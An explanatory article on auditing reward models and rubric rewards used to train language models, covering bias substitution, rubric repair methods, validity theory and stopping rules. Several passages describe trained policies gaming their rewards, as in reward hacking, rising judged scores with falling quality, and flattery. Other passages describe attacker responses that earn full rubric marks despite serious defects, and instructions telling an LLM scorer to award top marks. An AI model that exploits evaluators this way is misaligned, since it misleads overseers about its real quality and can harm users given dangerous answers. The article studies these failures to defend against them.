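|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
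| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and any change in sycophancy was not statistically significant. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the repair a success. Without the penalty, training left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

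The experiment shows less clearly what caused the damage. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact, which would reduce accuracy whether or not the policy also became more confident. The penalty was also strong, since at λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.7 points to the reward, as much as a preference that 94% of labelers share.

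It's also doubtful that this reward model favored long answers to begin with. Fein and colleagues had found that recent Skywork models favored short answers on math problems. If this model did the same on ordinary prompts, the length penalty made its bias worse and doesn't meet the paper's own definition of a mitigation. The experiment is still good evidence that changing one feature of a reward can damage something the developer wasn't measuring.

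### What published repairs report

The researchers also surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish success. Five methods reduced true quality in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own new tests. One of the five, a linear correction by Fein and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, still improved quality for four of five reward models. Studies of another 12 methods reported that quality improved after optimization but didn't report changes in a stated list of other features. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure quality after optimization. None of the surveyed studies measured the trained policy's confidence.

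The other retested method fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and reward and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four recent reward models now favored shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation with length was stronger than before the repair. Auditors should therefore calculate such correlations within each prompt. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of the answers selected by one reward model also fell by 3.6 points after the repair.

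### Features nobody listed

The positive result assumes that the auditor has listed every spurious feature that might change. If the auditor in the example tracked only length and accuracy, the contaminated success would look like a success, and the harmful substitution would look like an overcorrection. In the goblin case, an auditor who tracked length, confidence and sycophancy would have had no reason to notice the goblins. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore says that a clean result rules out substitution only among the measured features.

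The auditor can use the formula for the shifts to build a better list with little work. Before training, the auditor labels a few hundred of the starting policy's answers for many candidate features and calculates how each one correlates with the feature the repair targets. Strongly correlated features are the most likely to shift. For example, in a set of 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, although it had no clear effect of that kind in the training experiment. After training, the auditor can also look for features that nobody thought to label by counting which words and phrases have become more common.

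The classification also uses only averages, so it could miss a policy that becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, since its average confidence may not change. The researchers would have caught this case because they also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Some features don't fit either category. Confidence, for example, is partly relevant to quality because the medical blueprint includes the right degree of certainty, and the paper's definition of substitution excludes drift in relevant features. A good measure of quality would detect the harm from such drift, but measuring true quality is the hardest part of the problem.

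### Adding the missing criterion

If a reward omits a dimension, the obvious repair is to add a criterion for it or a penalty for getting it wrong. The paper's definitions cover only repairs that remove an influence, but the argument about audit scores applies to any change in a reward. An added criterion for doses will respond to doses in the audit set because someone wrote it to.

An added criterion can also draw effort away from dimensions that are still missing. In the earlier effort model, suppose quality is √a + √b + √c for thoroughness, accuracy and clarifying questions, with nine units of effort to spend. The policy gives each unmeasured dimension half its proper weight. The developer first rewards only thoroughness, then adds accuracy:

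| Reward | Thoroughness | Accuracy | Clarifying questions | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness only | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.90 |
| Thoroughness and accuracy | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5.00 |

The repair improves quality and stops the policy from neglecting accuracy, but the policy now puts a third less effort into asking clarifying questions. An auditor who tracked only overall quality and doses would miss this decline.

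The best evidence for this kind of repair still comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Adding a criterion recovered part of the appropriateness the trained policy had lost, but the recovery was graded by criteria very similar to the added one.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric as written but randomly drops a share of each prompt's criteria at each training step. It keeps at least three criteria and scores all 16 responses to the prompt on the same subset. As a result, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary earns the point for "well-organized" only on some steps.

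Dropout doesn't change the average direction of the training signal, so any benefit has to come from the noise it adds. Suppose two responses both score four points above the group's average, one by gaining all four points on a single criterion and the other by gaining one point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria dropped at random, both keep an average lead of two points, but the standard deviation of that lead is two points for the first response and one for the second. The noise should therefore slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, though Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

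They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to grade answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. These are the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

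| 8-billion-parameter model | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| 30% dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| 50% dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a medical score of 27.7%, slightly worse than dropping none. An alternative method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ scored even lower, at 27.0%.

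The medical gains may be no larger than chance variation between runs. The largest, 3.0 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with half the criteria dropped. Yang and colleagues ran ordinary dropout twice only in this setting, and the other run averaged 23.1%. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from only one run with dropout and one without.

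Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them as a unit. In the reported comparisons, it scored 0.8 points higher than the stronger of two ordinary dropout runs and 2.8 points higher than the weaker.

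Randomly dropping criteria can't add a missing dimension. It could also weaken protection against a rare danger if the relevant criterion is absent half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must never be dropped, but they didn't test this.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use a language model to find gaps in a rubric before any policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, alternates between attack and repair for up to seven rounds:

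1. An attacker writes a response that should satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. A verifier checks that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair agent revises the rubric.
4. The method accepts the revision only if the response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria survive.

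In one example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. The attacker's response names Paris but puts it in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

Across nine sets of response pairs, rubrics written directly by a language model identified the better response 70.1% of the time. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, accuracy was only 71.7%, so the concrete responses seem to matter. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, growing on one benchmark from an average of 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

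This accuracy can't establish that the repair worked, for the reason given above. The acceptance test has the same weakness, since only revisions that lowered the attacking response's score entered the rubric. Yang and colleagues got better evidence by training three Qwen models on the rubrics. Training on the repaired rubrics raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6% to 24.3%, while training on the unrepaired rubrics raised it to 18.2%. For Qwen3-4B, the repaired rubrics gave a win rate of 42.4%, only 0.7 points higher than the unrepaired ones.

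Adjusting a win rate for length makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how length, confidence or sycophancy changed. RubricArmor can add a missing dimension if the attacker finds it and the quality judge detects the defect. If both miss wrong doses, for example, seven rounds of attacks won't add a criterion for them. An auditor could plant known defects to find out which ones the quality judge misses.

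### Revising the rubric during training

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts from a different flaw, in which the judge credits content that isn't in the response. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge awards the point to a response that only mentions regional differences.

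In one test, researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When the researchers deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Auditors can run this test on any rubric reward without training a policy.

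MetaRubric has the judge score each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. At the end of each training stage, the method shifts weight toward groups of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites ambiguous criteria. It accepts a new wording only if the change improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. That last condition keeps the rubric from drifting toward whatever the policy already does, but it also prevents MetaRubric from adding a missing dimension.

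The table shows some of the results after training, as percentages:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard accuracy | Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.4 | 10.6 | 51.6 |
| Dr. GRPO | 76.6 | 13.3 | 70.8 |
| MetaRubric | 78.4 | 13.0 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric clearly beats ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO, which changes the training algorithm but not the rubric, comes close to MetaRubric on PubMedQA and slightly beats it on HealthBench-Hard. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence that repairing the rubric helped.

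Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-4B from the start on the final version of the rubric. Its HealthBench-Hard accuracy was 9.0%, compared with 8.8% before training and 10.6% after ordinary GRPO on the original rubric. If the runs were otherwise comparable, the final rubric was a worse training target than the original. Auditors of such a system need every version of the rubric and the policy trained on it at each stage, because they can learn little from the last version alone about the rewards that shaped the policy.

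The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Can it add a missing dimension? | Model families trained | Quality measured after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | No | Qwen | Yes, every 20 steps |
| RubricArmor | Yes, if its judge recognizes the defect | Qwen | Yes |
| MetaRubric | No | Qwen and Gemma | Yes |

All three report more than audit scores, but none of them shows in its main results how length, confidence and sycophancy changed in the trained policies. By the standard of *Reward Bias Substitution*, an improvement reported by any of the three could be a success or a contaminated success.

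### Testing a repaired reward

Suppose the developer of the medical reward adds a criterion for doses. The auditor can check the repair in five steps:

1. Write new conflict pairs about medicines that the developer didn't use when designing the repair.
2. Score the reference policies' responses with both rewards and compare the standard deviations.
3. Run the trial optimization on both rewards, with several seeds each, and compare the results at similar KL divergences.
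4. Measure the listed features and changes in word frequency in the trained policies' responses.
5. Repeat the tests for every flaw found in earlier rounds, since a new repair can bring back an old problem.

With two rewards, two starting policies and four seeds, the third step takes 16 short training runs. Using two seeds would halve that number but give only a rough idea of how much results vary by chance.

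Suppose the judges examine 500 answers from each policy. With the repaired reward, the share of answers with a wrong dose falls from 12% to 5%, while the share that give a diagnosis without expressing doubt rises from 40% to 55%. Both changes are well outside the margin of error. If overall quality has improved, this is a contaminated success. The developer might reasonably keep the repair, because wrong doses can kill, but should check how many of the newly confident diagnoses are wrong before training further.

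## Deciding how much optimization the evidence supports

At this stage, the auditor has to work out which uses of the reward the results support. The results measure different things, and a reward may handle doses well, ignore padding, and still fail in one part of a trial optimization. Combining the results into one grade would hide that failure, but rejecting every flawed reward would leave nothing to train on.

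### Kane's validity argument

The measurement theorist Michael Kane divides validation into two steps. The tester first states every claim that leads from a performance to a decision, then checks how well the evidence supports each one. Kane groups the claims into four inferences. Suppose a college uses a one-hour essay test to excuse strong writers from a writing course:

| Inference | Claim | Possible evidence | Possible rebuttal |
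|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score reflects how well the essay meets the rubric | Raters agree with experts' scores | Raters favor neat handwriting |
| Generalization | The student would score about the same on other topics | Scores on a second essay | The topic happened to suit the student |
| Extrapolation | The score reflects how well the student writes in college courses | Correlation with marks on term papers | Term papers take weeks of revision |
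| Decision | Excusing high scorers does them no harm | Excused students later write as well as similar students who took the course | Strong writers benefit from the course too |

Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for weak evidence for another. Even if raters agree perfectly on the scores for a test essay, those scores may be a poor predictor of how well students write term papers.

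Evidence that a reward model scores outputs accurately isn't enough to decide how much to optimize against it. Suppose a school readiness test correctly predicts which children will struggle in kindergarten. This doesn't justify making low scorers wait a year, because they may do no better afterward. The school has to compare low scorers who waited with low scorers who didn't. For a reward model, the equivalent evidence has to come from a training run.

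### The chain for a reward model

For the medical reward, the claim might read:

*Policy A will give better answers to health questions after GRPO training against version 3 of the reward, as long as it stays within 8 nats of its starting point. The questions come from adults without medical training who write in English.*

| Inference | Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
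| Scoring | The score reflects the blueprint | Label checks, conflict pairs, rewriting tests, tests of how components combine | A missing dimension or a bonus for length |
| Generalization | It does so for any question in the stated range and on repeated scoring | New prompts, different groups of users, rescoring | The judge misreads unidiomatic English |
| Extrapolation | It still does so for responses from a policy trained against it | Attacks, held-out criteria, trial optimization | Reward rises while judged quality falls |
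| Decision | Training to the stated limit helps users enough to justify the risks | Experts' comparisons with the starting policy, counts of dangerous answers | A rare but fatal error becomes more common |

Extrapolation is usually the hardest inference to support for a reward, because training changes the responses.

The KL limit protects users only in combination with a trial. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain kind of dangerous answer one time in 1,000. A policy that always gives that kind of answer, and otherwise behaves the same, is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats away, so an 8-nat limit would allow it. The limit is useful because the auditor has seen what this reward and training method do within 8 nats. The claim therefore has to name the reward and the training method.

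### Guidance for scoring with generative AI

*Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS, 2024) sets out the evidence that testing companies should collect when a language model scores essays. Much of its advice also applies to rubric rewards. It recommends more evidence for language models than for older scoring programs, because nobody can trace a language model's score to features that experts chose to represent the construct.

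The additional evidence includes:

- a written reason for choosing the model, based on trials of several
- the exact prompt, with the results of any other wordings tried
- repeated scoring of the same responses over time
- experts' reviews of the model's stated reasons and of responses at every score level
- tests with unusual responses, including ones that tell the model to give the highest score

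Casabianca and colleagues found that such instructions to the scorer raised scores with some language models but not others. Even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, GPT-4 didn't give the same scores every time, though a fine-tuned Llama model did.

They also compared an early version of GPT-4 with e-rater on essays from three tests. The table shows each system's agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

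| Test | GPT-4 | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, for graduate school applicants | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core, for future teachers | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL, for learners of English | 0.55 | 0.60 |

E-rater had an advantage because its developers fit it to human scores, while GPT-4 was given only the question, the rubric and the essay. Newer models would probably do better. For a reward, the pattern of GPT-4's errors matters more than the averages. On the GRE and Praxis essays, its median score was a point too high for essays that people scored 1, 2 or 3, and a point too low for those they scored 6. When a judge compresses scores this way, a policy gains less reward for producing an excellent answer instead of a mediocre one.

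### What zero failures can show

Some claims in the chain concern rare events, such as a dangerous recommendation. Suppose clinicians read 300 of a policy's answers and find none. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p and the answers are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

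The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

A sample of 300 answers with no dangerous ones doesn't show that the rate is zero, or even close to it. If one answer in 200 were dangerous, a sample of that size would still contain none 22% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the rate from 1% to 1.6%.

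The calculation also depends on how the auditor collected the answers:

- If clinicians notice only 60% of dangerous recommendations, zero failures shows only that the true rate is below about 1.7%.
- If the 300 answers are ten each to 30 prompts, and answers to the same prompt always succeed or fail together, the auditor effectively has 30 trials and a limit of 9.5%.
- If the 300 trials are attempts to fool the reward, they don't estimate how often a policy fails, because attackers don't sample at random.

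### A worked case

Suppose the developer has added the criterion for doses and wants to train policy A on all three subjects in the blueprint, up to 8 nats. The auditor and developer agree on standards before testing. The results below are invented.

| Inference | Check | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 200 new conflict pairs about doses | Better answer first in at least 90% | 94% |
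| Scoring | Redundant text, added and removed by rewriting | Adds less than 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Scoring | Emergency referral deleted from 100 long answers | Each scores below a brief answer with the referral | 100 of 100 |
| Generalization | Agreement with clinicians on 500 pairs from new prompts | At least 75% | 80% |
| Generalization | The same pairs scored again two weeks later | Order changes in under 2% | 1% |
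| Extrapolation | Six attackers with 200 scored attempts each | No edit that works on most new prompts | None found |
| Extrapolation | Trial to 12 nats from two starting policies | No fall in judged quality before 8 nats | Peaks near 10 and 11 nats |
| Extrapolation | Gain on held-out criteria in covered cells | At least half the gain on trained criteria | 18 points against 27 |
| Decision | Dangerous recommendations at 8 nats, 300 answers per subject | None in any subject | Medicines 0, new symptoms 0, long-term conditions 9 |

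The reward fails only the decision check, and only for long-term conditions. The starting policy made one dangerous recommendation in 300 answers on that subject, compared with nine from the optimized policy. If both policies were equally likely to make such recommendations, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The reward probably fails here because no component in the blueprint covers dangerous recommendations about long-term conditions. The earlier checks missed this gap because they concentrated on doses and emergencies.

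### Repair, narrow the use or stop earlier

Stopping earlier is the simplest response, but it works only if an earlier checkpoint meets the standard. At 4 nats, clinicians found two dangerous recommendations in 300 answers on long-term conditions, so the rate could be as high as 2.1%. Even the starting policy's rate could be as high as 1.6%. The auditor could test the 4-nat checkpoint on a new sample of 473 answers. If at most one was dangerous, the upper bound on the rate would be below 1%. The sample has to be new because adding answers to a failed sample until it passes makes a false pass more likely. Stopping at 4 nats would also give up some of the improvement on the other two subjects.

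Repairing the reward addresses the cause. Clinicians would write criteria for dangerous recommendations about long-term conditions. The auditor would then test version 4 with new conflict pairs and another trial, because a repair can make something else worse. Repair is the only option that could lead to a policy trained for all three subjects, but it takes the longest.

Narrowing the use is reasonable here because the failure affects one identifiable subject. The developer can remove questions about long-term conditions from training, but the answers to them may still change. In the goblin case, a habit rewarded under one personality spread to the others. After release, questions about long-term conditions should therefore go to the starting policy or to a different service. If the sorting software misses 5% of these questions, and the trained policy still gives dangerous advice in 3% of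 its answers to them, about 0.15% of the questions would get dangerous advice from the trained policy.

Suppose the developer narrows the use now and starts work on version 4. Removing a third of the subjects changes the training prompts, so the auditor repeats the trial. Quality again rises beyond 8 nats, and clinicians again find no dangerous recommendations in 300 answers on each remaining subject. The verdict is:

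*The evidence supports training policy A with GRPO against version 3 of the reward, on questions about medicines and new symptoms, up to 8 nats. For each subject, the rate of dangerous recommendations at that limit is below 1% with 95% confidence. The evidence does not support using the trained policy for long-term conditions.*

The limit is 8 nats, below the 10 nats at which one policy's quality peaked, because judges' ratings locate a peak only roughly. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence.

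This verdict covers training but not release. If the policy answered 100,000 questions a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 1,000 dangerous recommendations daily. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 answers, which takes 1,500 hours at three minutes each. A developer who can't arrange that much review needs other protection, such as a separate program that checks every dose, and evidence that it works.

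### What voids the argument

The textbook chapter *Validity in Psychological Tests* warns against treating validity as a permanent certification. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, lists developments that can overturn an earlier judgment, including a different population of test takers, new evidence, and changes in how experts understand the construct. For a reward, the most common ones are easy to specify in advance:

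| Change | First inference affected | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A component, its weight, the judge model or the judge's prompt | Scoring | Every check |
| New prompts, such as questions about children | Generalization | Conflict pairs and expert comparisons on the new prompts, then the trial |
| A different starting policy | Extrapolation | The trial and the count of dangerous answers |
| More optimization, or a different training method | Extrapolation | A trial that goes past the new limit, and a new count |

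Each change also affects every later inference in the chain. For example, if the developer wants to continue from 8 nats to 11, the conflict pairs still count as evidence, but the clinicians' 600 answers don't, because they came from the policy at 8 nats.

Some changes happen without any decision by the developer. A company that hosts a judge model may update or retire it, so Casabianca and colleagues consider models available only through a provider's interface unsuitable when scores must stay consistent for a long time. Medical knowledge also changes. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, a criterion based on the old limit starts to reward a dangerous answer.

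### Monitoring during training

The auditor should write the stopping rules before training begins. At each checkpoint, the developer records the KL divergence, the average and spread of each component's score, the length of responses, and changes in word frequency. Clinicians also read a sample of answers. If the rate of dangerous recommendations has risen to 2%, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the clinicians find one, the developer should pause the run until a larger sample shows how common dangerous recommendations are.

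A rising reward may mean that the judge has become more generous. Testing companies check for this by having raters score the same stored responses in every scoring period, which they call trend scoring. Casabianca and colleagues recommend it for language models too. If the policy's average reward rises by 0.5 points between two checkpoints while the average for 500 stored responses rises by 0.3, most of the apparent improvement probably came from the judge. The stored set should include some recent responses, because a judge's scores may drift only for the kind of answer that the policy now writes.

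The rules should also cover concerns that nobody can yet quantify, since OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite expert testers' unease. For example, the rules could let any clinician pause training until someone has investigated a worrying pattern.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the developer can compare users' questions with the prompts in the audit. If 10% of users' questions concern children and no audit prompts did, the audit doesn't support claims about those questions, even if the policy seems to be doing well. Clinicians should keep reading random samples of answers, and the developer should investigate complaints and reports of injury. Users' ratings help less, because a patient may rate an answer highly before taking the wrong dose it recommends.

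A bad outcome counts against the reward only if a flaw in the measurement caused it. Messick distinguishes this kind of harm from harm that follows from an accurate score. Suppose emergency visits rise after release. If the reward favored needless referrals, the measure is at fault and the developer should repair it. If the additional patients needed emergency care, the reward worked as intended, and the resulting crowding in emergency rooms is a problem for health policy.

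### Disagreements about what validity means

Kane's method makes validity depend on how well the evidence supports a claim. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) instead defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, no argument can make a test valid if either condition is false.

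*Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) illustrates the objection to Kane with phlogiston, a substance that 18th-century chemists believed burning materials released. They had evidence for interpreting their measurements as measurements of phlogiston. Taken at face value, Kane's theory seems to imply that this interpretation was valid at the time, although phlogiston doesn't exist. A defender of Kane could reply that testers never have direct access to the truth and can act only on their evidence. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) separates the question of truth from the question of evidence by comparing validity to truth and validation to verification.

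An auditor who adopted the causal definition would prioritize experiments over correlations. Changing a dose and rescoring the answer directly tests whether accuracy affects the score, whereas 80% agreement with clinicians could have other causes. The auditor would also make a separate claim for each row of the blueprint. Whether a dose is right is a fact about the answer, but overall quality is a weighted sum whose weights people chose, so it may not be an attribute that exists independently and causes anything.

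However, the causal definition is too weak to justify optimization. In the earlier test with four answers, correcting the dose raised the score by 0.1 or 0.2 points, while thoroughness raised it by about 1.5. The reward meets the definition because accuracy affects the score, but a policy trained on it could still write thorough answers with fatal doses. Before training starts, an auditor also has to determine how well the reward measures accuracy, even if supporters of the definition could argue that this is a separate question.

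A stricter meaning of "measures" would change the verdict. *Validity and Truth* shows that the major theories of measurement disagree about its meaning. In classical test theory, scores can measure an attribute if the average score rises with it, so a reward with a length bonus could still measure quality. In a latent variable model with one dimension, scores cannot depend systematically on anything else once the attribute is fixed, so the same reward would not measure quality. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that neither logic nor data can settle which theory to use, and that the choice involves norms and values.

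### Whether consequences belong in validity

Cizek agrees with Messick that validity concerns what scores mean, but wants to exclude the consequences of using them. Whether a biology exam measures knowledge of biology is a separate question from whether a state should require students to pass it to graduate. If the requirement made more students stay in school, that would be a reason to keep it, but it wouldn't show that the exam matched the biology curriculum. Cizek also points out that nobody has produced the single integrated judgment that Messick's definition calls for.

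On this view, an audit would produce two reports, one on what the scores mean and one on whether the developer should train on them. The second would cover costs, alternatives and the interests of the people affected, as evaluations of public programs do. Keeping the reports separate would prevent a developer from citing higher user numbers as evidence that a reward measures medical quality. In the worked case, someone other than the measurement specialists might decide whether a 1% limit on dangerous recommendations is low enough.

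The separation is harder to maintain for a reward than for an exam, because a trial optimization provides evidence for both reports. The nine dangerous recommendations were a consequence of using the score, and they also showed something it failed to measure. Cizek allows for such cases and takes an example from Robert Guion's 1980 presidential address to the American Psychological Association's division of industrial and organizational psychology. Guion described an experiment in which people packed golf balls from an assembly line. When the line was very close to the workers, women packed faster, because men had longer arms on average and found the space cramped. The men's higher failure rate showed that arm length was affecting a measure of packing speed. Messick would also count that result against the measure, so in practice the two views differ mainly over who decides and what each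 report contains. An auditor can use the same trial as evidence for separate verdicts on the score's meaning and its use.

### Scoring without an explicit construct

Some automated scoring systems have no explicit list of features that represent the construct. Developers fit a model to human ratings, with a language model's embeddings or thousands of word patterns as inputs, and accept it if it predicts new ratings well. Casabianca and colleagues note that the validity of such scores depends more heavily on the quality of the human ratings.

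The TOEFL results show why this approach is attractive. The second human rater's scores correlated 0.70 with the first rater's, 0.79 with GPT-4's, and 0.84 with the average of GPT-4's and e-rater's. The sample was small, and averaging scores removes some random error regardless of what they measure. Still, a developer could reasonably ask why a system needs a blueprint if it predicts a rater's scores better than another rater does.

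On this view, an audit would drop the blueprint and spend the money on more expert ratings. That could work if experts kept rating the policy's newest responses throughout training and could notice every serious error, but it would be risky if they rated only ordinary responses before training. In the worked case, the reward agreed with clinicians on 80% of pairs from new prompts, which met the standard. A developer who relied on that figure would have trained on all three subjects and released a policy that gave dangerous advice in about 3% of its answers on long-term conditions.
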